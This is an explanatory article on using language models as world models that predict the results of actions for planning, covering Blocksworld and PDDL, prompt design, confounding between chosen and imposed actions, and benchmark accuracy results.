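# Language models as action-conditional world models for planning

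## What do planning and world models mean here?

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a present situation to a desired one. Examples include deciding which delivery truck carries which parcel, or how a household robot should fetch a cup from a closed cupboard. A system that looks ahead needs to predict what each available action would lead to, and the component that makes these predictions is a world model. For a long time people wrote world models by hand as formal rules, or trained them on records of a single environment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer another source. Their training text contains a great deal about the consequences of actions and events, so a user can describe a situation, name a hypothetical action and ask what would happen. Researchers disagree about how far a planner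 can rely on the answers, and about whether language models plan at all or only reproduce text that looks like a plan.

### States, actions and policies

A state is a complete description of a situation at one moment. An action is something an agent (the robot, program or player making the choices) can do in a state. A goal is a condition that a state can satisfy. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal.

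In the simplest case, each action has one certain outcome, given by a transition function T(s, a) = s′, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Together, these three make up one transition. If the outcome depends on chance, the function is replaced by a probability distribution, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018), a paper on software that generates text adventure games, gives the example of a command, "go up", that succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise drops the player into an earlier room. Here P(upper room | s, go up) = 0.75 and P(earlier room | s, go up) = 0.25.

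In the broad sense, a world model is anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or what the agent will observe next. It can be a list of rules or a neural network. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the model can take each prediction as its next input, which produces a simulated run called a rollout, and that the predictions serve some decision.

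A policy takes a state and returns an action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats policy and world model as complementary mappings: the agent takes the history and produces an action, then the world model takes the history plus that action and produces the next state. An agent can act on a policy alone, but a world model also lets it predict the outcomes of several candidate actions before choosing one, which is called lookahead. A world model can also serve a new goal without relearning how the environment works, whereas a policy usually suits only the goal it was developed for.

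### When the agent sees only a description

Often the agent doesn't see the environment's state directly. It receives an observation, which in most work on language models is a piece of text that leaves out part of the state. In the formal version of this problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), each action changes a hidden state and yields an observation that depends on that state. Li and colleagues give the example of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the description of a room may omit the contents of a closed drawer even though they affect what happens later. The same text can also stand for different states. Côté and colleagues note that an adventure game may print "taken" whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, and a player who later meets a locked blue chest needs to know which it was.

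The usual remedy is to give the predictor the history in place of the unseen state. It then estimates P(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given every observation and action so far. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model this way. In *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), the text in the prompt stands in for the agent's belief state, its estimate of what the hidden state might be. Because a prompt has limited room, that text holds only recent history and can omit early facts.

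A summary must preserve only those distinctions between histories that affect future observations, a criterion that *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) takes from older work on predictive representations. The summary must therefore record whether the player has the blue key, but it can usually omit the order in which the player walked through two empty rooms.

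### One move in Blocksworld

Much of the research on planning with language models uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand moves blocks on a table until they form a required arrangement. The state is fully visible, and a short list of facts describes it completely. One such fact is that a block is "clear", which means that nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. Each of the four actions has preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand), facts it adds to the state and facts it deletes.

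| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |
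| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |

In an example with three blocks, six facts describe the initial state: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, C is clear, B is clear, and the hand is empty. The action is to unstack C from A. Its preconditions are that C is on A, C is clear, and the hand is empty, and all three hold. The action deletes those three facts and adds two: the hand holds C, and A is clear. The next state therefore has five facts: A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear, A is clear, and the hand holds C.

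*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions about actions and plans, gives the general rule as s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which removes the deleted facts from the state and then puts in the added ones. An action is applicable only if the state contains all its preconditions. Facts the action neither adds nor deletes stay the same, and a predictor has to get these right too. For example, a predicted state that correctly puts C in the hand but loses track of B is wrong.

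Picking up A in the original state is illegal because C is on it, so A is not clear. Picking up C is also illegal, even though C is within reach and the hand is free, because "pick up" applies only to blocks on the table. C has to be unstacked instead. This second case is easier to miss because "pick up" and "unstack" would be interchangeable in everyday English.

Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Pursuing one part of the goal without considering the other doesn't work. If A goes onto B first, B can't be moved onto C without taking A off again. If B goes onto C while C is still on A, A ends up beneath both.

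### PDDL, classical planners and verifiers

Researchers usually state such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file lists the possible kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. With the predicate names found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the unstack action looks like this:

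```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for blocks, which C and A fill in the example above. Effects marked "not" are the facts that the action deletes. The domain file is therefore an exact world model of the puzzle.

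A classical planner is a program that takes the two files and searches for a plan. Fast Downward, which Helmert (2011) describes in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, starts at the initial state, works out which states the applicable actions lead to, and continues from there. It uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to choose which states to explore first. Predicting the result of one action is trivial for such a program, but the search is difficult because there can be so many states. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

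A verifier has the easier job of checking a finished plan. Starting from the initial state, it tests each action's preconditions and updates the state, then tests the goal at the end. The standard verifier is VAL. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that they could build it only after a planning competition had fixed what PDDL descriptions mean, and therefore what counts as a valid plan. VAL checks a plan only against the PDDL files. If the files omit that block A is glued to the table, a plan that moves A can pass.

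Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model guarantees neither soundness (every plan it produces is valid) nor completeness (it finds a plan whenever one exists). A verifier can make up for the lack of soundness by discarding invalid plans, but it cannot supply a plan that the model failed to find.

### What a language model computes

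A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), that add up to one. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if the text so far describes a state and an action and asks for the result, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. However, these are probabilities of wordings, and several wordings can describe one state. The probability that the hand holds C, for example, is split between "the hand holds C" and "C is in the hand". The original training adjusted the network to make the next token of existing text more probable, without testing whether a predicted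 state was correct.

Reasoning models use the same mechanism, but further training has taught them to write a long intermediate text before they answer. This training commonly rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can write down a step and the state that follows, then go back if it reaches a dead end. A reasoning model asked only for a plan may therefore also predict the states along the way. The intermediate text can be very long. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one planning task.

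### Four jobs for a language model

A planning system can use a language model as a policy, which proposes actions. In the Blocksworld state above, a good proposal would be to unstack C from A. The system can also use the model to predict results, giving it the state and that action and expecting the five facts back. It can ask the model whether a state meets the goal, how promising the state looks, or whether a finished plan is valid. Or it can ask for a whole plan, given only the initial state and the goal. One model may do several of these jobs. In Reasoning via Planning, a method discussed in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023), the same language model proposes actions and predicts the states they lead to. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests plan writing and plan checking as separate tasks.

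Being good at one of these jobs does not make a system good at the others. In chess, for example, the rules are a perfect world model because they determine the result of every legal move, but a beginner who knows them still plays badly. Playing well also requires judging which moves to consider and which resulting positions are better.

An agent can also learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward in each state without learning to predict the next state. This is called model-free reinforcement learning. For a similar reason, a correct plan is weak evidence of lookahead. A simple recipe solves any Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often follows it. The recipe requires keeping track of the blocks but not comparing the outcomes of alternative actions.

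More accurate predictions do not always lead to better choices. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two actions, A and B, whose true values are 80 and 100. Suppose a model values A correctly. If it values B at 200, it is off by 100 but still picks B, the right action. If it values B at 70, it is off by only 30 but picks A. Planning therefore depends on whether the errors change the decision, which average accuracy does not measure.

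Test results show the same unevenness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open-weight models on a harder, open-ended version of the ACPBench questions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on validating a plan, 76.2% on giving the state after an action, 39.2% on questions about which actions are applicable in a state, and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become applicable. Some of this spread comes from the form of the question, because listing every applicable action is harder than checking one. Averaged over models, accuracy on applicability was 15.5% when the model had to produce the answer and about 82% when it only had to reply yes or no, where guessing would score about 50%.

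Question form is probably only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers and found that two underlying planning abilities explained them better than one, with strength in one unable to make up for weakness in the other. The first ability covers single steps, meaning whether an action is applicable and what it changes. The second covers what is reachable across the whole space of states. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but had little effect on the second. The study left out the strongest proprietary models, so its scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, where the gap between the two abilities may be narrower.

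The order of difficulty also varies. When Kokel and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in 2024, it scored lowest on validating plans, at 52.5%.

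## What is a language model asked when it is given a hypothetical action?

When a planner asks a language model what an action would lead to, the prompt determines which facts the model is given and what form the answer takes. The prompt may not specify whether somebody chose the action for a reason or the planner is imposing it, and the answer can differ between the two cases.

### The parts of the prompt

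*Qwen-AgentWorld*, which describes language models trained to simulate computer environments, includes a full prompt for simulating a Linux terminal, the text window in which a user types commands. The prompt starts with a task description, which says that the model must act as the terminal and produce the exact screen contents after each command. It then defines the action space, in which the agent may send keystrokes, including control keys such as the one that interrupts a running program, together with a waiting time.

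The initial state lists the operating system, the installed software, 16 GB of memory, 41 GB of free disk space and the current folder. Worked examples follow. In one, the agent types a command to download some code, and the terminal shows the download starting. In the next, the agent waits three seconds without typing, and the terminal shows the download finishing. The last part is an optional simulation instruction. Here it specifies a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software package downloads fully and then fails to install.

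The history follows as a conversation, with the agent's commands in the user's turns and the terminal's responses in the model's turns. The candidate action is the last user turn, and the model's reply is the prediction. To compare three commands, a planner can send the prompt three times, changing only the last turn.

A detailed initial state narrows the range of plausible answers. If the prompt gave no figure for disk space, the model would have to guess whether a large installation fits. The simulation instruction, by contrast, specifies the outcome, and in this example it contradicts the 41 GB in the initial state. Such an instruction is useful for exposing an agent to rare faults during training, but a planner predicting whether the installation would succeed has to leave it out.

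Some prompts also explain how the environment works. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the rules for actions, objects and scoring, along with one or two example transitions from a different game. Without the rules, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, and it usually did worse.

Their games also show that "what happens next?" can cover both an action's direct effect and the changes that follow in the environment. Turning on a sink changes the sink, and the running water then fills a cup underneath. When GPT-4 had to predict both in one step, it more often wrongly left properties unchanged, including ones it got right when asked only about the changes in the environment. A prompt should therefore make clear how much time the prediction covers, as the waiting time does in the terminal example.

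### The form of the answer

Suppose a folder holds two files, report.txt and notes.txt, and the action is to delete report.txt. The planner could ask for any of these answers:

| Form | Answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full next state | The folder holds notes.txt, followed by every other fact about the machine | Errors in copying facts that did not change |
| Changes only | Remove report.txt | A missed change goes unnoticed |
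| Next observation | A new, empty command line | The text can be right while the model has lost track of the state |
| Free-text summary | "The report is gone." | Details needed later drop out |

Wang and colleagues compared the first two forms, using JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Listing only the changes helped GPT-4 when nothing had changed, because it could return an empty list, but usually hurt its performance when something had. They suggest that GPT-4 could already write a full state in the correct format, so the shorter form only made the task more complicated.

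Asking a language model to predict the next observation suits agents, because their logs already consist of actions and responses. However, Linux normally prints nothing after a successful deletion, so a model that has lost track of the deletion can still predict the correct response. The mistake appears only when the agent lists the folder later. Predictions are also hard to score, because a real terminal prints times and process numbers that no simulator could reproduce. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a second language model as a judge, with instructions meant to keep it from penalising mismatches in such details.

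A free-text summary is easy to read but hard for a program to check. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues list systems that choose from fixed labels, such as ratings of a disaster's impact. Labels are easy to score, but a system limited to them cannot describe an outcome that is not on the list.

### Chosen actions and imposed actions

Whatever form the prediction takes, the model derives it from a conditional probability learned from text. Much of that text describes actions that people chose for reasons, and those reasons often bear on the outcome.

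In a constructed example, 100 of 1,000 house fires are severe and 900 are minor. People call a fire crew to 90% of the severe fires and 10% of the minor ones. With a crew, 50% of severe fires and no minor ones destroy the house. Without a crew, 90% of severe fires and 10% of minor ones do.

| Fires | Number | Houses destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, crew called | 90 | 45 |
| Minor, crew called | 90 | 0 |
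| Severe, no crew | 10 | 9 |
| Minor, no crew | 810 | 81 |

If a crew went to every fire, 50 of the 1,000 houses would be lost, or 5%, compared with 180, or 18%, if no crew went to any. But in these records, fire destroyed 45 of the 180 houses where someone called a crew, or 25%, and 90 of the other 820, or 11%. Someone who knew only the 25% and 11% figures might wrongly conclude that calling a crew more than doubles the risk of losing a house.

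The usual notation for an imposed action is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. In the example, P(destroyed | call) = 0.25 but P(destroyed | do(call)) = 0.05. The first is the probability of destruction among fires where somebody decided to call. A planner needs the second, which is the probability if the call happens regardless of how bad the fire is. They differ because severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the decision to call and whether the house is destroyed.

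Stating the severity in the prompt removes the error. In the records, 50% of severe fires with a crew ended in destruction, compared with 90% without one. For minor fires, the figures were 0% and 10%. They would be the same if the call were imposed, because once the severity is known, the decision to call gives no further information about the fire. If the planner doesn't know the severity, it can use back-door adjustment, which means asking about each kind of fire separately and weighting the answers by how common that kind is among all fires: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%. Half of the fires with a crew are severe, so taking the weights from those fires alone would give 25% again.

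A real language model doesn't learn about fires from a table like this one. Its training text also includes safety advice and plain statements that fire crews save houses, so the model may well give the right answer. The example shows only that predicting records accurately does not guarantee the right answer.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats the gap between seeing and doing as a basic barrier for language models. It argues that a world model can handle this gap better because its transition function takes the action as a separate input, but acknowledges that such a model can still learn spurious correlations from passive data. This limitation removes much of the advantage, since a transition function fitted to the fire records without the severity would also return 25% and 11%, even if its input were labelled an action.

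The same problem occurs with medical records. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the next entry in intensive-care records from 127,332 patients. To simulate a treatment, they add an order for it to the record and have the network predict what follows. Doctors start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so a network could learn to associate the order with low pressure. When they tested pairs of drugs with opposite effects, the wrong drug moved forecasts of the values the treatment is meant to correct in the same direction as the right one. An inert drug barely changed the forecasts. The network did reproduce side effects, which fits this explanation because doctors rarely choose a drug for its side effects.

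### When a model's own actions count as evidence

A related error can occur when a model generates the actions itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told what the expert knew, learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. If the model now picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, an error the paper calls a self-delusion.

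When a language model chooses an action without knowing some hidden fact, it should update its estimate of that fact on the action's effects, but not on the choice itself. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If an expert who knows θ chose the action, the updated probability of θ is proportional to P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a). If the model chose the action without knowing θ, P(a | θ) drops out, which leaves P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

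The second example has five slot machines and shows how the error can persist. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 at random. Treating this as the expert's choice raises the probability that machine 3 is best from 20% to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33%, which is still above the initial 20%. The correct figure is about 8%. In one sample run, the model played a poor machine in 19 of 20 rounds.

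They remedy this by training the model to treat its own actions as interventions. During training, the model chooses an action without the hidden information and learns to predict the real result that the environment returns. The expert, who has the information, then reveals what the right action would have been, and the model learns to make that action more probable.

Recorded demonstrations are not enough to predict the result of a hypothetical action. If the model's action differs from the expert's, the record does not contain the result of the model's action. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help, because another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact.

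*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the error could look in a language model. A model is asked about a research paper whose author it doesn't know, and it guesses "Maxwell". It then continues the text as though somebody who knew the author had written that name. Douglas and colleagues propose training the model further on the results of its own actions, which requires no expert. For example, a model that imitates a successful stock trader without the trader's private information will sometimes lose money, and those losses then enter the training data. They proved that repeated retraining removes the error in their formal setting, and found that it reduced the error in small networks playing simple games. Chatbots are also trained on their own outputs, which may reduce the problem, but these experiments did not test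 chatbots.

### Asking about outcomes further ahead

When a model is asked about the final result of an action, its answer also depends on what people in its training data did after that action. Douglas and colleagues use a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. A model trained on their games would therefore favour starting with a heart, although a player who starts with a diamond and keeps choosing diamonds is certain to win.

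Leaving out intermediate states causes a similar error. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. In the past, the agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, so "enter the forest, then hug" averages close to 1 in its records. An agent that committed to that plan in advance would average 0.25. Staying at home earns 0.6, but a planner relying on the records would choose the forest.

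Rezende and colleagues conclude that, in general, any information about the environment that guided the recorded actions but is missing from the model acts as a confounder. The choice of what the model outputs therefore matters. A summary that mentions only "a bear" omits the kind of bear, which past decisions depended on, whereas a prediction that includes the kind lets the next step take it into account.

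### Tests on language models

In a direct test from marketing research, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 supermarket products. When they had the model fill in other details, a higher price also led it to give a higher past price for the product and a higher price for a competing one. Such links are reasonable in ordinary shopping data, but they are errors in an experiment that changes one price and holds the rest fixed. The simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices and less when the product was cheaper, whereas in a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell steadily as the price rose.

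Adding details to the prompt helped only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia included a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, which is too rigid for real customers. Explaining that the price had been drawn at random worked better, reducing the error for every model they tested by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also had the model act as an expert on customer behaviour instead of as a customer, so explaining the random draw may not account for the whole improvement.

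Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds in which a hidden factor reverses the apparent direction of an effect. Small language models trained for the test received four records from a world and predicted the result of setting one quantity to a chosen value. The predicted effect had the wrong direction in 29 of 50 worlds when the records were passive observations, but the right direction in 41 of 50 when they were records of imposed changes.

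The mixed case is more informative because its prompt contained useful evidence. With two records of each kind, the model got the direction right in 18 worlds and reversed it in 19. When the passive records were removed from the prompt, the model got the direction right, without retraining, in 7 of the 9 worlds in that follow-up test. This suggests that a history full of actions chosen for unstated reasons could mislead a planner's model even if the prompt also contains proper experiments. However, Xun's models were tiny by current standards and worked with numerical records instead of ordinary language.

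A model's earlier mistakes can also affect its later answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models became on later turns. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning models. One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that, in ordinary text, a passage full of mistakes tends to continue with more.

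### When hidden facts matter

In Blocksworld the worry is small because nothing is hidden. Unstacking C from A leads to the same next state whatever the reason for the move. The same holds for any environment where the prompt includes all the relevant facts. Ortega and colleagues add that the error should be negligible if the observations reveal nearly everything about the hidden facts.

Hidden facts are also harmless if they did not influence the recorded choices. Li and colleagues collected their training records from GPT-4o, which received only the text of each environment, so it could not have chosen a drawer based on hidden knowledge that a cup was inside. Hidden facts can cause errors when the agent had information that the world model's training data omit. For example, if the agent's instructions mentioned a file called utils.py and the training data omit those instructions, the data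 may show only that every attempt to open the file succeeds. When a planner then uses the world model to predict the result of the same command on a machine without the file, the model may return invented contents.

Even when the state description is complete, the records may lack some combinations of state and action. If people called a crew to every severe fire, no record would show what happens without one. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyGoal* that a model trained on such data can learn what usually follows a state and ignore the action. They studied models that predict images and physical positions. One model, trained on an agent that always moved towards a block, failed on a task that required avoiding the block, although the individual positions and movements were familiar. Even models that received exact positions instead of images made worse predictions on new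 goals.

Unrecorded facts are probably more likely to cause errors in a prompted model than in one trained on the logs of software agents. The people in the prompted model's training text could see a fire, hear a patient or remember last week's price, but often wrote down only what they did and how it turned out. A planner can reduce this risk by including in the prompt whatever those people would have known when they chose an action. If those facts are unavailable to the planner, it can state in the prompt that the action was chosen without regard to them.

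## How accurate are the predictions of a prompted model?

The most direct way to test a prompted model is to give it the true state, or the true history up to some point, and one action, then compare its prediction with what the environment did. Mistakes can't build up because each test item starts from a true state or history. The scores still depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. For GPT-4 and later models, published results range from 0% to more than 90%.

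### GPT-4 on small text games

In 2024, Wang and colleagues released ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a dataset of 76,369 transitions from 31 text games. Each game illustrates a scientific or everyday idea, such as mixing paint or getting bath water to the right temperature. They collected the transitions by following a winning run of each game and trying every valid action that departs from it by one step. A state lists about ten objects with their properties, and GPT-4 received the whole list.

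They scored the action's direct effect separately from the change that follows in the environment. They also separated transitions that change the state from those that don't, because a model that copied the old state would always be right when nothing changes. The table gives GPT-4's best scores across several versions of the prompt.

| What GPT-4 predicted | Correct when something changes | Correct when nothing changes |
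|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Change that follows in the environment | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The combined score of 59.9% can be higher than the 49.7% for environmental change because many actions, such as picking up an apple, cause no further changes. In a separate test, GPT-4 predicted game progress, meaning the game score and whether the player had won or the game had ended. It was right 92.1% of the time with the rules in the prompt and 61.5% without them.

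GPT-4 predicted simple on/off properties well. Its errors were mostly in values that it had to calculate, such as a temperature, or that required common sense or scientific knowledge, such as the aperture of a camera.

Four of the researchers also did the task, on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. This shows that people can do the task, but it is weak evidence of the size of the gap in general, because the researchers knew the dataset well and had chosen the transitions so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right.

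### What exact match penalises

Wang and colleagues could ignore wording because GPT-4 filled in a structured list of properties. Free text is harder to score. Li and colleagues used exact match, which accepts a prediction only if it is identical to the environment's response, and also required the model to predict correctly whether the task was now complete. They tested seven models on ALFWorld's household tasks, SciWorld's simple science experiments, TextWorld's adventure games and WebShop, an imitation online shop. Each model was given only instructions at first (zero-shot), then three examples as well. The table shows four of the models' scores before and after the examples were added.

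| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% → 64% | 41% → 56% | 0% → 11% | 57% → 62% |
| GPT-5 | 35% → 67% | 13% → 49% | 9% → 44% | 46% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 45% → 61% | 4% → 40% | 58% → 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% → 77% | 57% → 73% | 18% → 49% | 59% → 57% |

Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13% on SciWorld, far below the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Three examples raised its score to 49%, probably by showing it how SciWorld phrases its responses. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it how a laboratory works.

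The phrasing in text games can be odd. In one ALFWorld kitchen, a mug is described as "on the cabinet 3", although it is inside the cabinet. If the game's response uses the same phrase, a model that writes "in cabinet 3" predicts the state correctly but fails an exact-match test. Li and colleagues note that exact match understates accuracy in TextWorld for this reason.

Missing information also lowers some of the scores. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the prompt included the full initial state, even the contents of closed cupboards. The WebShop prompt did not list the products on sale, so the model had to invent search results, and examples helped less. In a fifth test, which involved imitating the responses of software tools, every model scored 0% with or without examples.

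Examples in a prompt can supply facts as well as wording. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol imitate a simulated online shop and used another language model to score the results. They then added to the prompt five recorded steps from earlier sessions, chosen for their similarity to the current action. The score for factual content rose from 64.6 to 78.9 out of 100. The format score, already 97.3, rose by about one point, so the recorded steps evidently did more than show the model the format.

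Further training on recorded transitions helps much more than a few examples in the prompt. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, calls the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models one of the field's most consistent findings. Part of that gap probably comes from wording, since a fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of responses in the environment's style. *MemWM* (2026) uses an alternative to exact match called structured state fidelity, which checks whether a predicted state preserves the facts that matter for behaviour.

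### Scores on real agent steps

AgentWorldBench, the test that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*, measures how well a model predicts a computer system's response to an AI agent's action. For each item, the model receives the action and the true history of the run up to that point. The 2,170 items come from runs of five AI agents on tasks from nine established benchmarks. They cover terminals, software engineering, calls to external tools, web search, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

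A second language model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real response and gives it a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

- **Format:** whether the text follows the conventions of the system, such as the layout of a terminal.
- **Factuality:** whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether the response agrees with itself and with earlier steps.
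- **Realism:** whether the simulated system behaves like the real one.
- **Quality:** whether the response is complete without being padded.

The final score is the average mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The judge requires an exact match for anything the model could have worked out, such as the result of a calculation, but accepts any plausible value for details such as the time on a clock.

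The Qwen team had three models score the same predictions to test how much the choice of judge mattered. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, but all three ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

Among models not specially trained as simulators, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6. All three judges gave their lowest marks for factuality. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 on tool calls and 66.3 on software engineering, but only 37.3 on web search, where no other model in this group scored higher.

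A score of 58 reflects the average of the judge's marks, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. If a mark of 1 counts as 0 and a mark of 5 as 100, it corresponds to an average mark of about 3.3. Suppose an agent opens a file and the model predicts the wrong contents in a perfect terminal layout. A judge might give the prediction 5 for format, 1 for factuality, 4 for consistency, 3 for realism and 2 for quality. It would then score 50 out of 100, even though it would score zero by exact match and could easily mislead a planner.

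A correct answer in slightly different words scores zero by exact match but may get nearly full marks from a judge. There is no way to convert one kind of score into the other, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 73% on SciWorld is not evidence that laboratories are easier to predict than terminals.

Long and colleagues ran four parts of AgentWorldBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with the original prompts and judge. Its score on each part differed from GPT-5.4's by less than three points. They also applied the same marking scheme to three simulated business systems.

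| System | Format | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 66.2 | 41.7 | 55.8 |
| Software engineering | 70.0 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| Android phone | 94.2 | 47.9 | 62.8 |
| Web browser | 92.8 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Online shop | 97.3 | 64.6 | 77.3 |
| Dietary management | 96.7 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Employee benefits | 94.4 | 82.2 | 88.9 |

The gap is widest for the web browser, where GPT-5.6 Sol usually produced a properly structured page but much of the content was wrong. The business systems probably scored higher because a small database and a limited set of rules determine their responses, whereas a new web page can contain almost anything.

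### Preconditions and effects

A predicted screen contains incidental text as well as the effects of the action. Questions about preconditions and effects isolate the part that a planner needs. *ACPBench* (Kokel and colleagues) used yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with 1,040 open-ended questions from 13 planning domains.

In one question about packages, trucks and aeroplanes, the model has to list every fact that would become true if package p3 went into truck t1 (p3 is in t1) and every fact that would become false (p3 is at its old location). In another type of question, it has to list every action that is possible in a given state, usually fewer than ten. In both cases, one missing or extra item makes the whole answer wrong.

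The best model on both tasks was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 89% on predicting effects but 44% on listing the possible actions. GPT-4o scored 78% and 25%. Some of the difference between the tasks comes from the scoring rule, which requires the whole list to be correct. If a model judged each of eight actions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right 43% of the time.

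When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists that contained no invented actions, o1-preview's score rose to 57%. A missing action can make a planner miss the only route to the goal, while an invented one can lead to a plan that fails when the agent tries it.

o1-preview made some surprising errors on effects. It missed that a block is clear after the hand stacks it on another block. It also missed that a planetary rover's camera loses its calibration after taking a picture, but that rule is specific to the domain and can't be inferred from common sense. Adding the formal PDDL description to the prompt raised the score of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, from 76% to 88% on effects and from 21% to 32% on listing possible actions. Most of the difficulty with listing actions therefore remained even with the exact rules in the prompt.

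These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a 1,000-token limit on most answers may have cut some reasoning models short. However, listing possible actions was again harder than predicting effects for the models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026.

Huang and colleagues also found signs that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements of the same answers were right 50% of the time.

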